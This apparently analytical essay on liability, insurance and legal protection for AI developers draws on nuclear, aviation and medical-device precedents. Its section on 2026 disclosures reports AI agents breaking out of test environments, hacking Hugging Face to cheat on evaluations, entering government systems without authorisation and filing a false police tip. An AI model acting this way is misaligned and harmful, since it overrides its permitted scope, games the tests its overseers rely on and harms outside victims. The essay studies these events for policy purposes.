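An indemnity need not weaken a firm's incentive to take care if its price reflects the firm's risk. Suppose the state promised to pay the full $10 billion, and charged the firm $100 million without the safety programme or $50 million with it. The firm would run the programme, because its total cost would fall from $100 million to $70 million, including the cost of the programme.

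The firm would never volunteer for this, because it can stay uninsured and expect to pay only $30 million. The indemnity has to be compulsory, as Trout proposes for developers of large AI models. Paying the full price would also make the firm shut down the system that was worth only $50 million.

The state also has to know whether the firm is running the programme. If the state charged $100 million either way, the firm would save nothing by running it. According to Trout, the US government's indemnity fees for nuclear plants depended only on each plant's maximum power output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

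Shavell finds that compulsory private insurance leads a firm to take the right level of care if insurers can observe what it does, but can otherwise reduce care. He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its staff, better training doesn't lower the premium. The utility might take more care without insurance, because its own $200 million would then be at risk.

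Lawmakers could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. A $10 billion minimum would exclude the $3 billion developer, even though its assets far exceed the $50 million in harm expected with the programme. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may keep out firms that should be allowed to operate.

Another possible remedy is to make a parent company or other controlling party liable when the firm can't pay. Investors who want legal protection ask for the opposite. Shavell expects extending liability this way to reduce risk if those parties have assets of their own at stake and can control what the firm does.

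### Why firms may spend too little even when they must pay

Safety research often benefits a firm's rivals. Suppose five developers each face the same 1 per cent risk and can pay for all the harm. Research costing $120 million would halve the risk for all of them. It would be worth $250 million to the group but only $50 million to each developer, so none would pay for it alone. They could split the cost at $24 million each, but each would prefer to let the other four pay.

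Legal protection makes this problem worse. If each developer had only $3 billion at stake, the research would be worth $15 million to each and $75 million to the group, so even a perfect agreement to share the cost would fail. With immunity, the research would be worth nothing to any of them. Trout points out that liability makes cooperation easier, because it gives a few developers a reason to fund research that would otherwise need support from a vast number of potential victims.

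Not all safety work has this problem. Customers want AI systems that make fewer things up, so a firm that reduces such errors can win business from its rivals. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of this work but too little research on rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily see or reward it. Research on new ways to build and control AI systems is especially easy to neglect, because the firm must pay for it up front and others can often use the results.

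Competition for customers can also make safety more expensive. Suppose the $20 million programme delayed a new model and sent $60 million in profits to a rival. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would bear total costs of $130 million with the programme and $100 million without it, so it would not fund the programme. Most of the $60 million is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it.

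Unconditional protection wouldn't help, since the firm would still lose the $60 million. Conditional immunity might help, because the rich firm would then pay $80 million with the programme and $100 million without it. But it wouldn't work for the firm with $3 billion in assets, which would rather face its expected legal bill of $30 million. Requiring every developer to run the programme could work better, since the rivals would be delayed too.

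The evidence that AI developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive rather than strong. Trout cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and press reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after release. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent said that safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included biased AI decisions, and Trout infers that respondents considered catastrophic risks especially neglected. The change in wording is weak support for that inference, and the survey measured opinions rather than what firms spent.

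Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurers could help fund shared safety research if the law required developers to buy cover for catastrophes. Public grants could also fund this research.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on liability and investment comes from manufacturing, medical devices and small aircraft. None of it directly measures how much a firm spends on care after the law protects it from liability.

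*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) examines how liability affected research and development at large manufacturers between 1984 and 1987, based on what the firms paid for product liability insurance. At the average level of liability costs, liability increased research and development, relative to the size of the business, by 15 per cent. It also increased research at low to moderate costs, but reduced it at very high ones. A limit on liability might therefore encourage research at firms with extremely high liability costs and discourage it at most others.

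The link between liability costs and research was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. This is consistent with firms trying to avoid lawsuits over unsafe designs, but product research also includes work unrelated to safety. The comparison covers different industries over only a few years, and firms with high liability costs may do more research for other reasons. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* reviews a wider set of evidence and finds a mixed record. Liability sometimes leads to new safety measures, but it can also discourage products that are safer overall and carry an unfamiliar risk.

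Between 1985 and 2005, some US states protected doctors by capping damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial harms. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) compared patents for medical instruments across states and years, and found about 14 per cent fewer where such caps were in force. Most of the effect appeared after five years. They found no similar fall in patents for measuring and testing instruments outside medicine, which makes a general decline in invention a less likely explanation.

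In their model, a cap has two opposing effects, so patenting could have risen or fallen. A cap makes doctors more willing to use a new device that helps patients but could lead to lawsuits, and less interested in devices whose main attraction is a lower risk of being sued. The second effect seems to have been larger. Patents fell most in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, while the fall in dentistry and optics was small and statistically insignificant.

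This is fairly direct evidence that protecting the users of a technology can reduce demand for safer versions of it. An AI developer or a supplier of monitoring tools might lose sales in the same way if lawmakers protected the businesses that use AI. But patents don't measure safety, and some of the missing inventions may have been of little use to patients. The caps had no significant effect on the most valuable or least valuable fifth of patents, as measured by citations in later patents. The study also provides little evidence about protecting device makers themselves, since the caps mainly concerned doctors.

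Lawsuits against device makers had a different effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced mass litigation in that period. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products in the affected categories. Product introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo found no fall in patenting and no slowdown in the firms' other product categories.

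Products that firms introduced after litigation had fewer and less serious reported problems than earlier ones, and the firms seemed to put more resources into safety technology. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because products that attract thousands of lawsuits are likely to be unusually bad. But the study suggests that firms can introduce fewer products while doing more safety work, so the number of new products is a poor guide to how liability affects care.

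The same study includes a case of conditional protection. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that medical devices approved under the strictest federal safety review should not face product liability lawsuits under state law. Litigation over those devices declined, and firms avoided the slowdown in new products that accompanied such litigation. This shows that conditional protection can encourage new products, but it doesn't show whether firms took more or less care after passing the review.

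The study of small aircraft has the cleanest design, although it doesn't show how protection changes what firms spend on care. Before 1994, an American aircraft maker could be sued over a plane it had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended most product liability claims against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once the planes were 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes before and after the makers' liability for them ended, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003.

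Accidents became less likely. A rough comparison in the 2008 paper put the fall at 38 per cent, but the later published estimate was about 13.6 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners flew the planes less often and less at night, and they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. With less hope of compensation from the manufacturer, they had more reason to protect themselves.

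But the manufacturers had built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. Helland and Tabarrok used that fact to separate the owners' response from the manufacturers'. In their model, a manufacturer pays a share *s* of the loss *L* from an accident, and the owner bears the rest. Π is the probability that no accident happens, and it rises with the manufacturer's care *q* and the owner's care *e*. Each side spends on care until another dollar would save it only a dollar:

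- Manufacturer: *s* × Π*q* × *L* = *C*′(*q*)
- Owner: (1 − *s*) × Π*e* × *L* = *g*′(*e*)

Here Π*q* and Π*e* are the gains in safety from a little more care by each side, and *C*′ and *g*′ are the costs of that extra care. Lowering *s* gives the owner more reason to take care and the manufacturer less, so accidents could rise or fall overall. The study measured only the owner's side, so it provides no evidence that legal protection makes a manufacturer spend more on safety. Its model predicts that the manufacturer would spend less.

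The Act seems to have increased production. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability, and started again soon after the Act passed. New planes can make flying safer even if each manufacturer takes no more care than before. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase, and estimate that the fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often.

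The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so lawsuits may not explain the whole fall in sales. Still, this is the best evidence among these studies that heavy liability can make people less safe. It applies to AI only where the new product replaces something more dangerous. Limiting liability could prevent accidents if it brought a safer model into use, but it could cause more of them if it brought a risky system into a new area.

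## Does legal risk stop AI testing and incident reporting today?

Nobody has data on AI comparable to the counts of patents, products and accidents available to researchers who studied medical devices and small aircraft. The best evidence would be a documented case of a named organisation dropping a particular test or report because of legal risk. Interviews and surveys are weaker, because people can overstate their fears or blame legal risk for a decision they made for other reasons. Assertions without evidence are weaker still, especially from people who want the law changed. Most of the evidence on AI testing is of this last kind, although in one area criminal law creates an obvious obstacle.

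### Tests that can produce illegal images

Some image generators can produce child sexual abuse material. The direct way to check a model is to ask it for such an image, but a tester who gets one may have committed a crime. US federal law bans making or possessing realistic images of this kind and has no exemption for safety testing. People charged with possession have a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but this is little help to a team that wants to try several thousand prompts.

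Developers can partly work around the problem by testing separately whether a model will make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. A model that can do both can probably combine them. But these tests don't measure how often the model's safeguards would stop a determined user, or show whether a fix has worked.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, has called on Congress to create a safe harbour for developers who test their models for child sexual abuse material in good faith. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run the tests. Ministers said existing offences prevented developers from testing, so the authorities could act only after someone had made and shared an image. A US bill from 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage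 developers to screen their training data for abuse images.

Pfefferkorn's and the ministers' claims about developers' behaviour are assertions, but they are unusually credible because a company's lawyers don't have to guess how a jury might react to a test record. The public evidence still doesn't identify a company that cancelled a test. The law also doesn't excuse every failure. In January 2026 users were getting Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Its developer could have found much of that problem legally by testing on pictures of consenting adults.

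An exemption from the criminal law would need rules about who may test and what happens to the images afterwards. Victims would lose very little, because they could still sue over anything the model later made for users.

### Outsiders who test without permission

An outside researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave looks much like a user who wants it to misbehave. Company terms often ban such attempts, so the researcher may lose their account and may also worry about a legal claim for unauthorised access to a computer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) calls on AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

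Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers were afraid to test or to publish. In at least one documented case, a company punished a tester. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen after he got the generator to reproduce frames from well-known films. The ban didn't stop his testing, because he opened new accounts. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't have prevented the ban, since a company can close an account without going to court.

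Better data are available for computer security. In a 2016 survey by a working group that NTIA had convened, 60 per cent of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92 per cent said they generally coordinated their disclosures with someone. Most therefore reported flaws even though fear of legal action was common, but a survey of active researchers misses anyone who left the field because of that fear.

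Outside testers have gained fairly little legal protection since 2024. The US Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research as computer misuse, but it isn't clear that "security" includes testing whether a chatbot is biased or gives dangerous advice. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that their difficulties came mainly from account bans and similar controls rather than from that law. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI companies, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

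### Lawyers and the investigation after an accident

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods provide much stronger evidence from interviews, but their research is about cybersecurity. They found that lawyers often discourage written reports after a security breach because a plaintiff could use them in court.

When a company with cyber insurance has an incident, its first call is often to a hotline that connects it with a lawyer. The lawyer then hires the investigators and controls who sees their findings. Even the insurer may not see them, which makes it harder for insurers to learn which precautions work.

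The Capital One case shows why lawyers do this. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's data breach. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court took these facts as signs that the bank would have commissioned the report even without a lawsuit. Organisations learn from such reports by sharing them widely, but here the sharing counted against the bank.

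Trout and colleagues expect AI companies to behave the same way, but this is still mostly assertion. They want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. They think investigators should ask whether managers ignored warnings from tests, as aviation investigators do. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask the same question, so requiring reports alone could make companies more careful about what they write in them.

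### Protected reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such near misses, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it reports with their names on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can ring them for details. The analysts then return the strip as proof of filing, remove anything else that identifies the reporter and add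 the report to a public database.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. Someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The person must not have had another violation in the previous five years, and the FAA can still record that they broke the rules.

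The system has collected more than two million reports, which shows that people will use it but not how many accidents it has prevented. It gives much less protection than AI companies usually ask for. It doesn't stop a passenger from suing, and it excludes accidents.

Trout and colleagues want a similar voluntary database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It might work well for near misses, such as an agent that tries to break out of a test environment and fails. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the details of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. Employees may also fear their employer more than the government, and a regulator's promise wouldn't remove that fear.

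Under the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, nobody can sue a company for sharing signs of a cyberattack, such as malicious code, if it follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. The company keeps its legal privilege when it shares the information, and regulators generally can't use the information to bring a case against it. But customers can still sue over the break-in itself.

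The Act's protection did not guarantee much sharing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the volume shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was in force, partly because one large contributor stopped taking part.

It also has a habit of expiring. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a later extension carried it to 30 September 2026. A company that shares information after that date needs a further extension to be protected. Trout and colleagues ask for long-term reauthorisation of "CISA" to support a centre where AI companies could share threats. (They spell out the initials as the federal cybersecurity agency, but the law has the same initials and is the one that keeps lapsing.)

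The 2015 Act would probably cover a hacking technique that an AI agent used, but it is poorly suited to other AI safety findings. For example, a discovery that a model deceives its testers is not obviously a sign of a cyberattack. NTIA suggested in 2024 that the government might consider a separate safe harbour for companies that share safety information with each other.

### The disclosures of 2026

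AI companies disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents in 2026 even though they had no general immunity from lawsuits. The most serious involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards turned off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat.

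OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, based partly on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. One came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

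OpenAI has published a document that would be very useful to a plaintiff trying to prove carelessness, so fear of lawsuits does not always stop companies from writing down what they know.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google and Meta also disclosed cases of their agents entering outside systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health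 Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*.

So legal risk did not stop these companies from running dangerous tests, searching their records for bad results or publishing some of what they found. It could still have made them slower or more selective. The dates of three incidents give some idea of how large those effects could have been.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
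|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics site | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

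OpenAI moved fastest where the victim had already gone public. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Once OpenAI found evidence that its models were responsible, it took a day to say so. Hugging Face was already investigating by then and might well have traced the attack anyway.

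The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion into its Medicare site. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the agent's first access, to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI only discovered the intrusion in August, so it had known for between 10 and 40 days when it sent the email.

That contrast fits the idea that companies disclose faster when they are likely to be caught. But the Australian case was much less serious, since the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names rather than patient records. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company worried about lawsuits might give the same explanation, but there is no direct evidence that lawyers caused the delay.

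Most of the delay in reporting the false tip in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about it. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it in late September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Better monitoring could have removed most of that delay, while a legal shield for reports could have saved a couple of weeks at most.

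OpenAI also had no standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, and it acknowledged that the wider industry had none either, according to SiliconANGLE. On 16 September it published a reporting framework and six cases. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on what it calls its "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware attributes to security concerns.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than these six cases, and that many were not yet public. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make models misbehave, and the total includes failed attempts to get round safeguards. Companies also routinely publish some results of this kind. For example, Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported attempted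 escapes in 1.5 per cent of runs in a test where the model couldn't finish its task any other way.

Still, the companies choose what outsiders see. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the alert of 27 June. In a negligence case, that alert might matter more than anything the agents did in July. OpenAI described the alert in its own report, but the independent reviewers did not assess how staff had handled it. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR nevertheless praised the access it received as an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

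### What happened to the companies that disclosed

Hugging Face had the most obvious reason to sue but chose not to. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the company joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) considered the matter settled between the two companies, but pointed out that nobody had decided who would pay next time.

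In return, Delangue wanted OpenAI to release complete records of the models' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also told CNN that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long fight with the biggest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview. A richer victim might have sued and made disclosure much more expensive.

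Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI broke state laws on unfair competition and computer access, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It says that the incident forced it to divert work and resources, and that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion knowingly or through wilful blindness. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

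The lawsuit gives some support to the theory that disclosure creates legal risk. LASST objects that OpenAI turned off the models' safeguards and gave the models tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI itself had revealed in July that it turned off the safeguards, and its August report discussed tasks that might have been impossible. But LASST is asking for a court order to stop OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, rather than for money. Its founder hopes that this would push the industry to change how it develops AI.

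After Anthropic disclosed the false tip and other incidents, President Trump's new AI task force responded on 9 October by threatening companies that keep quiet. It said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences, and that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to back up the threat.

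If the government can enforce such a duty, hiding an incident becomes a legal risk too. Suppose a company expects disclosure to cost it $10 million in claims, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the incident will come out anyway and lead to the same claims. Staying silent would save it $5 million on average. A penalty of more than $10 million for concealment would make disclosure cheaper, without reducing what victims could claim.

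A company that publishes an account of an incident may also give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, a reason to investigate, as well as giving plaintiffs evidence. The FTC can demand documents from companies it investigates. NTIA notes that in some cases the FTC has had companies' algorithms destroyed because they were developed with unlawfully obtained data.

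Anthropic published its October report ten days after LASST sued OpenAI, so one lawsuit against a rival did not stop it from publishing. But the largest developers have reasons for disclosure that smaller firms lack. They are under constant scrutiny, they can afford good lawyers, and several of their executives were asking for stronger regulation at the time. A start-up that sells monitoring tools might not disclose a serious flaw in its own product.

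Neither existing model of protected reporting would have given OpenAI much protection in the Hugging Face case. The aviation system excludes accidents and crimes. The 2015 Act might have protected OpenAI from liability for sharing details of the software flaw, but not from claims over the break-in or its decision to keep the test running. An immunity broad enough to cover those claims would also have blocked the LASST lawsuit, which seeks to make OpenAI test its models more safely.

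## Did private nuclear power depend on a public guarantee?

People who argue that investors need protection from lawsuits often cite nuclear power. In the 1950s, American companies told Congress that they would not run reactors without such protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and the companies then built more than a hundred reactors. Several proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow from the Act.

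The Act protected companies that wanted to build and run reactors, so its history is mainly evidence about activity. It also provides some evidence about care, because Congress later made every reactor owner pay for accidents at other companies' plants.

### What the industry told Congress

Nuclear power was a government monopoly until 1954, when Congress opened it to private companies. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history published with the support of the US nuclear regulator, General Electric raised the insurance problem before the law passed. Francis McCune, who ran the company's atomic business, told a congressional committee that one accident could cost more than the total assets of a supplier or an insurer. He wanted companies to buy whatever private insurance they could get and the government to cover the rest.

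Other companies were less worried. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, said it would build a reactor anyway and expected insurers to find a solution within three or four years, though smaller companies might hold back. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, then asked companies what they needed. General Electric and two utilities wanted a quick answer from the government, while Westinghouse and three utilities were willing to wait. Representative Chet Holifield, who wanted the government to build reactors itself, joked about how cautiously companies were entering an industry they had demanded be private.

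By March 1956 the companies had hardened their position. Consolidated Edison still planned to build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction.

Then the bill stalled for a year in a dispute over government-built reactors, and the delay provides a small test of the claim. The AEC's chairman reported assurances from industry that the delay would not hold up its reactor programmes. In early 1957 he said that companies were still investing because they expected the bill to pass. That March, McCune told Congress that without the bill General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago. All the company's civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop if it couldn't get liability protection.

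The contracts are better evidence than the speeches, because any company would like free protection and has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs it, but General Electric had negotiated the right to withdraw from contracts with its own customers. The year of delay shows that the companies would spend a lot of money when they only expected protection. It doesn't show that they were bluffing, because a reactor can't cause a nuclear accident before it has fuel.

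### Where the $500 million came from

In 1955 a group of insurance executives studied the Atomic Energy Commission's records and concluded that a reactor catastrophe, although unlikely, could be worse than anything known in industry. That October they thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools to share the risk, which together could offer about $60 million to $65 million per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million of liability cover.

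Congress added $500 million of federal indemnity, for a total of $560 million. The $500 million figure had almost no basis in evidence. According to Mazuzan and Walker, a committee staff director suggested it because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, accepted it because he thought Congress would refuse to approve an unlimited indemnity.

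The AEC had wanted an unlimited indemnity, but Anderson was worried about the federal budget. The AEC argued that nobody could calculate a realistic ceiling, and that an unlimited indemnity would guarantee the public full compensation. Such an indemnity would also have protected General Electric completely, so the industry's demand for protection doesn't explain why Congress left victims to bear the losses above $560 million.

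The accident estimates kept rising, but the ceiling did not change. In May 1956 an AEC commissioner estimated that an accident at a fairly small reactor would cause at most $200 million in property damage, and Anderson asked why $500 million wouldn't then be enough. A month later the AEC's revised estimates went as high as $900 million for a plant the size of Dresden.

In March 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory finished WASH-740, a fuller study of a hypothetical reactor 30 miles from a major city. In its worst case, half of the radioactive material produced by the reactor's fuel escaped into the air. The accident would have killed between zero and 3,400 people, injured up to 43,000 and caused between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage, depending mainly on the weather. The highest damage estimate was more than 12 times the proposed ceiling.

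The study called such an accident extremely unlikely. The experts who were willing to guess put the chance between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, but the study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". A range that wide gives an insurer little help in setting a premium. If the accident cost $7 billion, the fair yearly premium per reactor could be anywhere from $7 to $70,000.

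Anderson used the bill to get safety reforms that the AEC had resisted. The final Act gave a committee of outside reactor experts a permanent legal role, required it to publish its reports and made the AEC hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC accepted these changes because it wanted the indemnity so badly, and General Electric and the insurance pools supported the expert committee. But the new duties fell on the regulator, and companies did not have to spend more on safety than their licences already required in return for their protection. The House voted down an amendment by Holifield that would have stopped the AEC from licensing a reactor if the experts objected.

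### Who pays for a $10 billion accident

The operator of a large reactor must first buy a fixed amount of private liability insurance. The American Nuclear Society gives the current amount as $500 million, up from $450 million before January 2024. A site with several reactors needs only one such policy, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975.

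The protection covers anyone liable for the accident, including the reactor's designer and parts suppliers. American law still lets a victim sue a supplier, so liability isn't strictly exclusive to the operator, but the effect is much the same because the operator's insurance and the layers above it pay the supplier's damages. Since 1966 the companies have also had to give up most of their legal defences after a major accident, including the defence that they were not at fault.

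The federal government originally promised to cover the next $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace that promise with retrospective assessments, which every reactor owner pays after an accident at any plant. Owners initially owed up to $5 million per reactor. Chief Justice Burger gave the breakdown as of 1978: $140 million from private insurers, $315 million from the owners of 63 reactors and the remaining $105 million from the government. Each new reactor reduced the government's share by another $5 million, and that share reached zero in 1982.

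In 1988 Congress raised the maximum assessment to $63 million per reactor. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to about $158 million, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme. The table shows how the rules of each period would divide a $10 billion loss.

| Who bears the loss | 1957 rules | 1978 rules | Today's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60m | $140m | $500m |
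| Reactor owners, through assessments | $0 | $315m | $9.5bn |
| Federal government | $500m | $105m | $0 |
| Victims, unless Congress votes more money | $9.44bn | $9.44bn | $0 |

If an accident happened today, reactor owners would pay $100 million for each reactor, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at another company's plant. The company that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor and would also bear the damage to its own plant.

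The owners' share is capped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can add a 5 per cent surcharge to the $158 million, which brings the total private money to about $16.3 billion. In a $100 billion accident, victims could count on about 16 cents for each dollar of harm. Once payments passed 15 per cent of the fund, a federal court would have to approve a plan for distributing the rest. The law commits Congress to consider further relief but sets no amount.

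The term "public guarantee" fits the early Price-Anderson Act better than the present one. For large reactors, the government no longer promises a specific amount. The companies' liability is still capped, and taxpayers would probably come under great pressure to help if an accident's damages exceeded the cap.

### Would the plants have existed without the Act?

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued Duke Power and the federal regulator. They wanted the courts to strike down the Act's liability limit. To bring the case, they had to show that the Act was harming them, which meant showing that the plants probably wouldn't be built without it.

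This gave both sides an odd incentive. Opponents of nuclear power had to argue that the Act was essential to the industry, while Duke Power, which benefited from the Act, could get the case thrown out by showing that it wasn't.

The trial judge, James McMillan, held four days of hearings and decided for the residents. He found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the Act. The Supreme Court accepted this finding in 1978, although it reversed his decision that the limit was unconstitutional.

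The finding is weaker than it sounds because it rested largely on what company officials told Congress in 1956 and 1957, and again in 1975, when they were asking for the protection. "Substantial likelihood" is also a fairly low standard, which courts use to decide whether someone may bring a case. When the Supreme Court considered the liability limit itself, it noted that nobody in the case disputed the need for one. The residents objected to the amount, $560 million.

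The court's answer about these plants in the 1970s also can't settle what companies would have done in 1957. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (McMillan, 1977), the judge described one of the plants as nearly complete, at a reported cost of about a billion dollars. A company that has already spent that much has a strong reason to finish, even if it would never have started without liability protection.

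One objection was that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had refused. Burger set this aside as speculation because private companies were in fact running the plants, but it is a serious possibility. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill that would have ordered the AEC to build several types of reactor, and the House sent it back to committee by only 203 votes to 191. Without Price-Anderson, the United States might have had publicly owned nuclear power, as Britain and France did.

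Japan's experience suggests that a liability cap was not essential. A 1961 law makes Japanese operators liable without limit, yet private utilities built dozens of reactors. However, the law also shields suppliers such as General Electric by making the operator exclusively liable, and it provides for government help if damages exceed the operator's insurance. The combined evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that suppliers needed someone else to take on the risk of ruin, but victims' compensation did not have to be limited.

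### A temporary law that runs until 2065

Congress originally hoped that the industry would need the limit for only ten years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978). It has extended the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, by 40 years to the end of 2065.

In 1955 the insurance executives expected private cover to grow as insurers learned more about reactors. It has grown from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but it has shrunk after inflation, because the original $60 million would be worth around $700 million today.

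Congress's repeated extensions of the protection could mean that the risk is still too large and uncertain for ordinary insurance, or that an industry rarely gives up a benefit once it has one. We can't tell which from the extensions alone, because Congress has never let the protection lapse for new plants long enough to see whether companies would build without it in normal market conditions.

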